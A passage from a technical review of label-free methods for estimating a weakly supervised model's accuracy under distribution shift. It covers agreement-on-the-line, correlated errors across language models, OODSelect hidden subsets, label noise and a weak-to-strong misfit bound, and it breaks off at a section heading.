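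Copies that differed only in the order or choice of training examples agreed almost as often on new data as on old. Their agreement line was therefore well above the accuracy line, so the estimates were too optimistic. The gap between the methods was also large on pictures of 65 everyday objects in four styles, where ALine-S was off by 10% to 14% with random final layers and by 21% to 110% with shuffled data.

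The source of variety matters less when training changes the model more. When the researchers fine-tuned all of CLIP, the errors on damaged pictures were 29% with random final layers, 70% with shuffled data and 34% with different subsets. In networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, all three methods gave matching lines. This may explain why different training data worked well for Jiang and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks also started from scratch. In a student like those of Jeon and colleagues, training changes only a new final layer on a frozen pretrained model, so the copies need random final layers, but they take little compute to train.

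Besides a matching line, an alarm based on ALine-D needs each model's own agreements to be informative. ALine-D had a larger error than ALine-S on 12 of the 16 shifts with strongly linear agreement. These included nine of the ten image shifts, where every model used the same CLIP features, but only three of the six text shifts, where the pool included several pretrained models. ALine-D probably did worse on the image shifts because models built on the same features are rarely far from the line, so their individual agreements add mostly noise.

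### Mixing models with different pretraining

Mixing model families seems to work for text. The same researchers fine-tuned 11 language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. The models' accuracies fell on one line, and agreement between them fell on nearly the same line. ALine-D's error was 1.6% to 6.3% on four question-answering shifts and 2.9% on SNLI. The researchers suspect that the models share a line because their pretraining texts were fairly similar. If so, that similarity could also lead them to make some of the same mistakes.

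Image models are harder to mix because pretraining on different pictures can put them on different lines, as the comparison of ImageNet and YFCC models showed. Models that haven't been fine-tuned are also risky to use. Among versions of the language model OLMo taken from different stages of pretraining and not trained on the task, accuracy on old data was only weakly related to accuracy on new data. A pool of chatbots that are prompted without fine-tuning may therefore have no usable line.

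### How often language models share wrong answers

Language models give the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% by chance).

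Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. In a regression on the first leaderboard, two models shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, likewise found errors about as correlated between companies as within them.

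Goel and colleagues measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. For models with accuracies *a₁* and *a₂* on questions with *k* options, their measure in its simplest form is:

**chance agreement = *a₁a₂* + (1 − *a₁*)(1 − *a₂*)/(*k* − 1)**

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

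Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to other companies' models of comparable accuracy, so replacing a weak reference model with a stronger one may introduce more shared mistakes.

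Similarity also affects weak-to-strong training. Over the 12 pairs and 15 tasks, students that were more similar to their supervisors before training tended to improve less. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Improvement is the rise from the student's starting accuracy, so these figures don't show how similarity affects the student's lead over its supervisor.

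### When agreement followed accuracy

Agreement can predict accuracy very well when models make different mistakes. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed eye-test charts to four chatbots in two modes each and asked which way each letter E pointed. They used the most common answer across all models, modes and human operators in place of the answer key. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with this consensus correlated with accuracy at 0.998. GPT in its fast mode agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of letters and was right on 97.0%, while Gemini's figures were 44.2% and 43.0%.

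The models tended to err in different directions. In fast mode, most of Claude's wrong answers were "down" and most of Gemini's were "right", so their errors didn't all add up to one false consensus. Each combination also contributed to the consensus used to grade it, which must have raised its score somewhat. A model's agreement with itself was useless as a sign of accuracy. Gemini gave every letter the same direction on 96% of the charts where all the letters pointed one way, but often chose the wrong direction.

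*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports a similarly close relationship between agreement and accuracy when models guess people's ethnicity from their names. Across eight settings, agreement among three models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. This correlation is weaker support for an alarm because it compares easy settings with hard ones, while an alarm has to compare two models on the same data.

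Even rare shared mistakes can matter. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement between models to check answers to science problems. A whole panel agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 problems. Four of these were genuine shared errors, each caused by a common convention or assumption, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole. Those four make up about 2% of the problems, and a 2-point error is four times the half-point deficit that Jeon and colleagues found on satellite images.

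### When models agreed on wrong answers

On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The majority answer differed from the best model's more often when that model was right than when it was wrong. Grading that model by its agreement with the majority would have penalized many of its correct answers.

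Expert judgment can differ from the models' consensus too. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compares three language models that classified what had gone wrong for pupils in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models' agreement was 0.769 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model agreed less with the human raters' agreed labels, and the models tended to make the same kinds of mistakes.

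Sampling one model repeatedly does not replace a varied pool of models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers to each question in every run. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. A smaller check suggested that GPT and two of three Claude models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that when an open-weight model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, most of that agreement comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer on each question, which further sampling only repeats.

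A judge that shares a model's errors can rank it above a more accurate model. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to mark free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct, and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models that resembled the judge got higher marks, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones, which got no credit for being right where the judge was wrong.

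### Agreement between free-form answers

Two free-form answers can mean the same thing without matching word for word. For short answers taken from a passage, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* scores one model's answer as if the other's were the correct one. The score is F1, which combines the share of words in each answer that also occur in the other:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

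If one model answers "in December 1941" and the other "December 1941", two of the first answer's three words match, as do both words of the second. F1 is then 2 × ⅔ × 1 ÷ (⅔ + 1) = 0.8, while an exact-match score would be 0. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) converts numeric and option-letter answers to a standard form before comparing them, because "0.5" and "1/2" could otherwise count as a disagreement. It keeps unreadable outputs separate.

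Another approach is to measure how unlikely one model's answer is according to another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run a second model over the finished answer and record the probability *pₜ* that it gives to each of the *T* tokens (words or parts of words):

**cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln *pₜ*)**

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 10. A high perplexity suggests that the answer is wrong. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, a wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a right one 73% of the time on average. The answering model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. But on factual questions from TriviaQA, that uncertainty often distinguished wrong answers from right ones as well as perplexity did, or better.

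On MMLU, the second model didn't have to be stronger, and models of similar size from different families worked well. This helps when supervising a very capable student, since a stronger model may not be available. But perplexity isn't a share of examples, and there is no evidence that its values on old and new data are linearly related, so it can't simply replace agreement in ALine-D's formula. Goel and colleagues leave open how to measure similarity for free-text answers.

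### How a pool of supervisors can mark down the better model

Imagine three supervisors built on the same pretrained model, and a student trained on labels from one of them. They classify tissue slides as showing a tumour or not. At a new hospital, an unfamiliar stain leads all three supervisors to make the same mistake on many slides, but the student isn't fooled. These are the results for 1,000 slides from each source:

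| | Old hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All four models are right | 730 | 640 |
| All three supervisors are wrong, the student is right | 30 | 120 |
| Exactly one supervisor is wrong, the student is right | 180 | 180 |
| Only the student is wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Student's accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Each supervisor's accuracy | 91% | 82% |
| Agreement of student and a supervisor | 85% | 76% |
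| Agreement of two supervisors | 88% | 88% |

Each supervisor makes 60 of the single-supervisor mistakes. At the new hospital, the student agrees with the supervisors' majority on 82% of slides, and each supervisor agrees with it on 94%. But the student's true accuracy is 94%, and each supervisor's is 82%.

ALine-D fails in the same way if the reference model is a second supervisor. With a slope of 0.9, the student's predicted lead in probits is 0.9 × 0.214 + 2 × (−0.469 + 0.9 × 0.139), or about −0.50. This puts the student roughly ten percentage points behind, when it is actually 12 points ahead. Accounting for agreement on the old data doesn't help much, because the supervisors shared few mistakes there.

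Now suppose the reference is an outside model that is right on only 80% of slides from each source, with errors unrelated to those of the student or the supervisors. It agrees with the student on 76.4% of slides from each source, while its agreement with the supervisor falls from 74.6% to 69.2%. The predicted lead is now +0.52, close to the true +0.64, even though this reference is less accurate than every supervisor.

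The supervisor's relatives have to be removed from the pool, even after the outsider is added. With two supervisors and one outsider as references, the average prediction is still negative, at −0.16.

### Assembling a pool

No study has tested a recipe for choosing reference models for a weakly supervised student, but the evidence supports the following steps:

1. Choose several reference models from outside the supervisor's lineage, meaning that they don't share its pretrained base and never trained on its answers. Fine-tune them on the old source's correct labels, starting from random final layers. For text, use several base models. For images, be more careful about mixing them, since they may not share a line.

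2. Train more than one copy of the student, each with a different random seed and final layer. Calculate a predicted lead for each copy, using only the outside models as references. If only one copy triggers a warning, another may be safer to use. Agreement between the copies is not evidence that they are right.

3. Check for shared errors on labelled old data that none of the models has trained on. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, shows how much familiar questions can distort a comparison. The apparent advantage of large commercial models over small ones in forecasting fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions settled after all the models' training data ended. In the tissue example, two supervisors are both wrong on 30 of the old slides, compared with about 8 expected by chance, and their similarity by the formula above is 0.27. The outsider's similarity to each supervisor is 0.

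4. Compare each pair with other pairs on the same questions as well as with chance, because a tempting wrong answer can catch unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* estimates how often two wrong models should match on each question from all the models outside the pair. Remove a reference that shares clearly more mistakes with the supervisor than with the student, or the other way round. If there are too few models to remove any, give the suspect ones less weight, much as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes for judges with correlated errors.

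5. Look at the predicted lead from each reference model before averaging. Old data can't reveal a mistake that models share only after the shift, but predictions with opposite signs may point to one. Correct labels for a few of the disputed examples can then help to settle the matter. In the tissue example, the student differs from all three supervisors on 180 new slides and is right on 120 of them, so labels for about 50 would probably be enough to expose the supervisors' shared mistake.

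## Checking whether the linear pattern can be trusted

ALine-D's prediction can be badly wrong if accuracy doesn't follow a line on the new data, even with carefully chosen reference models. Checking agreement can reveal some of these cases without new labels, because agreement usually scatters when accuracy does. But agreement can follow a line when accuracy doesn't, and ruling that out requires correct labels or some knowledge of how the data have changed.

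### Testing whether agreement is linear

Baek and colleagues point out that users can "sanity check" their method by testing whether agreement is on a line, which they don't claim is always true. The test is how closely pairs of reference models follow the agreement line. An *R*² below 0.95 is a reason for distrust, but a high *R*² isn't enough, and the residuals are more informative. If pairs typically lie 0.1 probits from the line, a predicted lead of that size is weak evidence of a real one. The plot also contains less independent evidence than its number of points suggests. Twelve reference models make 66 pairs, but each model appears in 11 of them, so one unusual model can shift 11 points.

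*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly in data without a spurious correlation. In data with one, both formed a moon-shaped curve instead of a line, and the agreement curve was higher than the accuracy curve. Estimates based on agreement would then be too optimistic, though someone who looked at the plot might notice the bend.

A straight agreement line is only evidence that the linear pattern can be trusted, because agreement doesn't depend on which answers are correct. The earlier student and supervisor differ on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with the student right on 120 and the supervisor on 80. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a tumour, and this changes the correct answer to 21 of the student's 120, the supervisor moves ahead by 101 to 99. The agreement plot stays the same, because every model gives the same answers as before.

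Agreement and accuracy can also become inconsistent when the correct answers stay fixed. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers divided images by how blue they were. This changed the ratio of rare features to dominant ones, and their theory predicts that such a change will make the two measures inconsistent.

### OODSelect: finding examples where better models do worse

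A line can hold for the new data as a whole and run the other way for a large part of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the old source and measure each one's accuracy on held-out old data.
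2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on each new example. This step needs correct labels for the new data.
3. Choose a number of examples, *S*, and search for the *S* new examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with old accuracy across models.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The method therefore gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce

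**correlation(old accuracy, weighted new accuracy) + λ × (*S* − sum of weights)²**

with both accuracies in probits. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to *S*, and λ determines how strictly. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final test.

One of their datasets, Terra Incognita, contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The models trained on pictures from three locations and were tested on a fourth. Across all 6,122 pictures from the fourth location, the correlation between the models' accuracy at the old locations and at the new one was 0.89. On a selected 1,000 of those pictures, about 16%, it was −0.77. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest were more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

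The chest X-ray result is more worrying, because the correlation turns negative on most of the new data. Models learned to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality from four collections of X-rays, and the new data came from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total. (The detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of the same size.) On a subset of 30,000, it was −0.99.

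For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset for which Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the *rank correlation*, which uses only the order of the models.

| New data | Models | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
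| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 710 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (objects in sketches) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions are the same with rank correlations, but two of the seven have the opposite sign. Rank correlation is more relevant for an alarm, because a reversal is a change of order. On the 1,000 Terra Incognita pictures, it was only −0.22. If the scatter is roughly normal, about 57% of model pairs swapped order, whereas a correlation of −0.77 would suggest 78%. On the 30,000 X-rays, the rank correlation was also −0.99, so nearly every pair must have swapped.

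*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. That range matches the sizes of the subsets in the table. Her statement is a fair description of the 30,000 X-rays, but it is too strong for subsets where the correlation is around −0.3.

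### Whether the selected examples form a real group

Searching for a negative correlation can produce one through selection alone. This is easy with a single student and supervisor. In the 1,000-question example above, before any answers changed, the two agreed on 800 questions and only the supervisor was right on another 80. Keeping just those 880 questions puts the student nine points behind on 88% of the data, but this shows only that the student makes some mistakes its supervisor doesn't.

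Salaudeen and colleagues' most important answer to this objection is that the negative correlations also appear in models that the search didn't use. That would be unlikely if the selected examples merely reflected quirks of particular models. The chest X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the models used for the search and the test came from different families, such as ResNets and vision transformers. Random subsets of reasonable size kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, so the selected examples aren't simply the hardest ones.

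This is convincing evidence that better models tend to be worse on the selected examples, but weaker evidence that these examples belong to a recognizable group. Salaudeen and colleagues used separate sets of models for searching and testing, but the same examples. They report that subsets of different sizes overlap more than chance would predict, but this would also happen if better models did worse on each example for a different reason. A stronger test would describe the group using half of the examples and check whether the description picks out the same pattern in the other half.

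Attempts to describe the groups have had mixed success. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all the new X-rays. The selected X-rays also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. The share with no abnormality was almost the same, at 39% compared with 38%, so the search hadn't just picked one of the two answers. For ordinary photographs, the researchers asked AI models to describe how the selected pictures differed from the rest. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although the dataset's classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people.

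Wrong labels could also explain this pattern. If the recorded answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, a better model is more likely to be marked wrong for answering correctly. The comparison with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because nearly every model fails on the hardest ones, which leaves little variation to correlate. Random labelling mistakes are unlikely to affect most of an X-ray collection, but the collections follow different labelling guidelines, so a model that learned the old guidelines well could do worse under the new ones.

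### What hidden subsets mean for an alarm

An alarm can't use OODSelect on unlabeled data. Salaudeen and colleagues tried a label-free alternative, selecting the new examples that were least similar to the old ones according to CLIP. Even very small selections often had a positive correlation, such as 0.52 for ten pictures from PACS. OODSelect also relies on many models. For VLCS, it took about 1,010 models before adding another changed the overall correlation by less than 1%, while a typical alarm might have a dozen.

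A user can split the new data by hospital, camera or date and fit an agreement line to each part. This could reveal a downward trend, but only under favourable conditions. If two equally accurate models answer yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, their agreement drops from 68% to 58% when their accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. But when their accuracy drops from 40% to 30%, their agreement rises from 52% to 58%, because they increasingly agree on wrong answers. The better models would then appear to improve on a part of the data where their accuracy is falling.

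A hidden subset of the test data can reverse the overall ranking of two models if it is common enough. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training of a text classifier with *invariant risk minimization*, which discourages reliance on cues whose link to the answer varies between sources. In the training data, a cue involving actors usually goes with the correct answer. When the cue pointed to the right answer, the ordinary model scored 87.0% and the invariant model 72.6%. When it pointed to the wrong one, the ordinary model scored 57.4% and the invariant model 67.1%. In a test set containing only these two kinds of example, the ordinary model would fall behind once the misleading kind exceeded about 60%.

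The same comparison is possible for a student and its supervisor on old data, where correct labels exist. Someone who suspects a shortcut can score both models on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, and separately on examples where it doesn't. A student that outperforms its supervisor only on the first group is likely to lose its lead if the shortcut stops working.

### How noisy labels turn the line downwards

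Label noise can reverse the trend for all the new data, as well as for a subset. Sanyal and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits and satellite images. In the digit experiment, small networks had to tell whether each digit was below 5, and the digit's colour was a clue. The researchers corrupted some of the training labels and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less informative. Networks that were more accurate on the old data were also more accurate on the new data when there was little label noise, but less accurate when there was a lot.

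For the satellite images, Sanyal and colleagues made the region a clue to what the image showed, corrupted labels with a probability of 50%, and trained more than 400 models. The outcome depended on whether the models had fitted all their training labels:

| Training labels | Fitted completely? | Old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positively correlated |
| Noisy | Yes | Negatively correlated |
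| Noisy | No, because of early stopping, smaller networks or stronger penalties | Positively correlated, but less strongly than with correct labels |

A model can't fit a wrong label using the features that determine the right answer, so it has to memorize the example using irrelevant, or nuisance, features. This does little harm on old data, but a shift in the nuisance features can reverse the model's answers. In simulations with noisy labels, adding training data raised accuracy on the old source but lowered it on the new one, because the model had more wrong labels to memorize.

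Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and answers yes if the total is positive. Suppose that it uses *k* nuisance features, with weights between τ and *M* in size. The shift pushes those features against a yes answer by γ on average, with a variation of σ. If *C* is the highest total that any example had before the shift, and *C* is no more than τγ*k*, then

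**chance that a yes becomes a no ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = *k*(τγ − *C*/*k*)² ÷ (2σ²*M*²)**

Suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and *C* = 1. With 25 nuisance features, the shift changes at least 12% of the yes answers. With 40 it changes at least 71%, and with 100 it changes nearly all of them. Many small weights can therefore change most of the yes answers, because the shift moves all their effects in the same direction.

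### From random noise to a weak supervisor's mistakes

It's unclear how far this applies to weak-to-strong training, because Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels at random and a weak supervisor's errors are largely systematic. They don't settle which kinds of noise make the effect better or worse.

Systematic errors should be less dangerous in one respect, because a student can often reproduce them by learning a rule and so has less to memorize. Students may also stop training before they fit every label, or train only a final layer, which limits how much they can memorize. The satellite results suggest that the trend would stay positive in these cases.

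A supervisor's rule may depend on a nuisance feature. If a supervisor calls every bird over water a waterbird, its student can fit the labels perfectly by looking at the background. The student doesn't have to memorize anything, so stopping training early might not help, and the student will fail when the backgrounds change. Weak labels could therefore cause the same failure as random noise, but without memorization.

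A rough check for memorization needs no correct labels. If a student matches its supervisor on 99% of the training examples but only 85% of fresh examples from the same source, it has probably memorized many labels that it couldn't have predicted. If the two figures are close, memorization is unlikely to be the problem, though the student may still have learned a bad rule. Testing reference models won't reveal whether the student memorized weak labels, because they were trained on correct ones. A direct test would be to train students on the same weak labels for different lengths of time and compare their accuracy before and after a shift for which correct labels exist.

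### Pools of models that hide a downward trend

Researchers can miss a downward trend because of the models they choose to plot. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the final layer of ten networks with different random starting points, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training raised accuracy slightly at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

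The downward trend disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph. The graph showed a vertical strip of models with similar accuracy on the old data but very different accuracy on the new data. An earlier study by other researchers had found the same strip and reported no trade-off. The downward trend was clearest among models that Teney and colleagues had trained to rely on different features from one another. These models covered a wider range of accuracies on the old data, and as that accuracy increased, accuracy on the new data first rose and then fell.

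Teney and colleagues also found downward trends in four of the five other datasets they tried. One consisted of paper abstracts from different periods, which a small language model sorted into 172 categories. Another was Waterbirds, where they measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. They suggest that mild shifts usually give a rising line, larger ones a vertical strip or a falling line, and extreme ones a flat line with low accuracy everywhere. They describe this ordering as informal and say it's difficult to estimate how common falling lines are.

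An alarm that relies on a pool of fully trained reference models would miss such a trend, because the pool isn't varied enough to show it. An easy improvement is to save copies of each model at several points in training and plot each model's path separately. The student's stopping point also matters, because the version with the highest accuracy on the old data may have passed its peak on the new data. This won't be true of every shift. On CIFAR-10.2, for example, stopping early only moved models along the line.

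### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

The datasets behind the linear pattern may make it look more reliable than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular datasets for testing models on new data don't contain shifts that lower the accuracy of models that rely on shortcuts. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the linear pattern no longer holds under those conditions. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the link between a spurious feature and the answer reverses, or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

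The benchmarks can miss a model's reliance on a clue that is absent from other data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), researcher Sanmi Koyejo describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a clue. The model might do well and fit the linear pattern at a second hospital where tubes are equally common, but the clue is missing in patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

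The criticism is strong when the question is whether models avoid shortcuts, but it is less decisive for an alarm, which only has to work on the shifts that actually occur. Several of these benchmarks come from real changes of hospital or camera, and if most real shifts resemble them, the line will usually be a good guide. The reverse inference is also risky, because a dataset can lack a line for other reasons, such as the small number of test slides in Camelyon17. Still, we can't treat the frequency of good fits in the literature as the probability that a new shift will have one. Someone running an alarm needs to check which shortcuts a model could have learned from the old data and whether they still work on the new data.

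### Whether success on one shift carries over to another

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for caution about validating an alarm on one shift with correct labels and then trusting it on others. The researchers fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on data like its training data and on seven other test sets.

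Models that do well on familiar data tend to do well elsewhere, so the researchers first removed that effect. For each new test set, they fitted a curve that predicts new accuracy from old accuracy, then correlated the residuals for each pair of test sets. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. Larger models didn't show a more consistent pattern. Accuracy could also vary widely between test sets. For example, OPT with 30 billion parameters, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7%, or about chance, on PAWS.

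A student that was above the line on one shift may therefore be below it on the next. The evidence covers only one kind of task and models fine-tuned on at most 128 examples. OPT models of every size also scored close to chance on several test sets, where residuals are mostly noise and can't show a stable relationship. Still, the evidence suggests testing an alarm on several labelled shifts, preferably ones that resemble the expected change.

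### Warning signs

Two of the signs in the table below need explanation. The check for whether a student is far off the line compares its agreements with the reference models to the line fitted to the reference models alone. Suppose the reference pairs are mostly within 0.03 probits of the line, while the student's pairs average 0.12 below it. By ALine-D's doubling rule, the student's accuracy would be 0.24 probits too low, or about eight points near 70%. A student far above the line is also unusual, but the explanation may be harmless. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models were above the line early in fine-tuning.

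A change in the relation between inputs and correct answers is the hardest sign to spot, because comparing models cannot reveal it. One option is to label about 50 new examples on which all the models agree. If such shared answers are right 98% of the time on old data, we would expect about one error, and five or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Five or more errors therefore suggest that either the correct answers have changed or the models share a new mistake. In both cases, their agreement is no longer a safe guide to accuracy.

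| Warning sign | How to look for it | Correct new labels needed? | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor linear fit | Plot agreement for all reference pairs and look for scatter or a curve | No | Accuracy that is off the line while agreement is on it |
| Student far off the line | Compare the student's agreements with the line for reference pairs | No | Mistakes that the student shares with the reference models |
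| Known label noise | Score the supervisor on old data, and compare how often the student matches it on training and fresh examples | No | Systematic errors that the student learned as a rule |
| Subgroups with different trends | Fit agreement lines by hospital, camera or date, and split old data by suspected shortcuts | Only to confirm | Groups that no record identifies, and groups where better models agree on wrong answers |
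| Changed relation between inputs and correct answers | Find out whether definitions or labelling rules have changed, and label some examples on which all models agree | Yes, except for the first step | Rare changes, and changes limited to examples on which the models differ |

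## Using the disagreement between student and supervisor

A student's accuracy can't fall below its supervisor's by more than the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 12% of the new data, the student can be at most 12 percentage points less accurate. Calculating this limit doesn't require a fitted line or reference models. The disagreement rate doesn't show which of the two is more accurate, but finding out only requires labeling the examples on which they disagree.

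### What the disagreement rate can show

As in the earlier example of 1,000 questions, only the disagreements affect the lead:

**lead = share where only the student is right − share where only the supervisor is right**

The lead therefore can't be larger in either direction than the disagreement rate *D*, which is 1 minus the agreement. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right in each disagreement. When the student wins a share *q* of them,

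**lead = *Dq* − *D*(1 − *q*) = *D*(2*q* − 1)**

With *D* = 12% and *q* = 0.4, the lead is 0.12 × (−0.2), or −2.4 points. With *q* = 0.6 it would be +2.4. A sample of 10,000 unlabeled examples is enough to estimate *D* with a standard error of about 0.3 points, but *q* can't be determined from the two models' answers. ALine-D in effect uses reference models to estimate how *q* has changed.

The limit is most useful when *D* is small. Someone who can tolerate a loss of three points doesn't need an alarm when the student and supervisor disagree on 2% of the new data. A rise in *D* after a shift makes both a larger loss and a larger gain possible.

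### Why disagreement can be a good sign

Under certain conditions, disagreement works entirely in the student's favor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for models that predict a number. A model's error is its average squared distance from the correct answer, and the *misfit* is the average squared distance between the student's and supervisor's predictions. Their theorem is

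**supervisor's error − student's error ≥ misfit**

It has three conditions:

- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, so a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This is true if training changes only a final linear layer.
- The correct function is in that set.
- The student is the function in the set that best fits the supervisor's answers, on the same distribution that is used to measure the errors.

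The proof treats each function as a point, with the distance between two points equal to the square root of their average squared difference. The functions available to the student form a convex region. The true function is inside this region, and the supervisor is usually outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor.

From the student's position, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees apart. Otherwise, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student wouldn't have been at the nearest point. In a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the other two squares. Here, the three squares are the supervisor's error, the student's error and the misfit, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's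 error plus the misfit.

In algebra, let *s*, *w* and *g* be the student's prediction, the supervisor's prediction and the correct answer, and let E be the average over the data. Then

**E(*w* − *g*)² − E(*s* − *g*)² = E(*s* − *w*)² + 2E[(*g* − *s*)(*s* − *w*)]**

The left side is the student's gain, and the first term on the right is the misfit. The last term corresponds to the angle, and the theorem holds because this term can't be negative.

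The student's gain over its supervisor was almost exactly equal to the misfit in synthetic experiments with 100 tasks. But when Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, so that the more capable one supervised the less capable one, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor. The same happened without a swap when they gave both models much less pretraining data, because the smaller model then learned the better representation. So even without a distribution shift, the misfit measures a gain only if the student can represent the truth better than its supervisor.

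The theorem's upper limit on a student's error was also inaccurate on some real data. This limit is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For one student that predicted a property of molecules, the limit was −0.16, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was about 5.0. The theorem's conditions can evidently fail badly in practice.

### Extending the theory to classification

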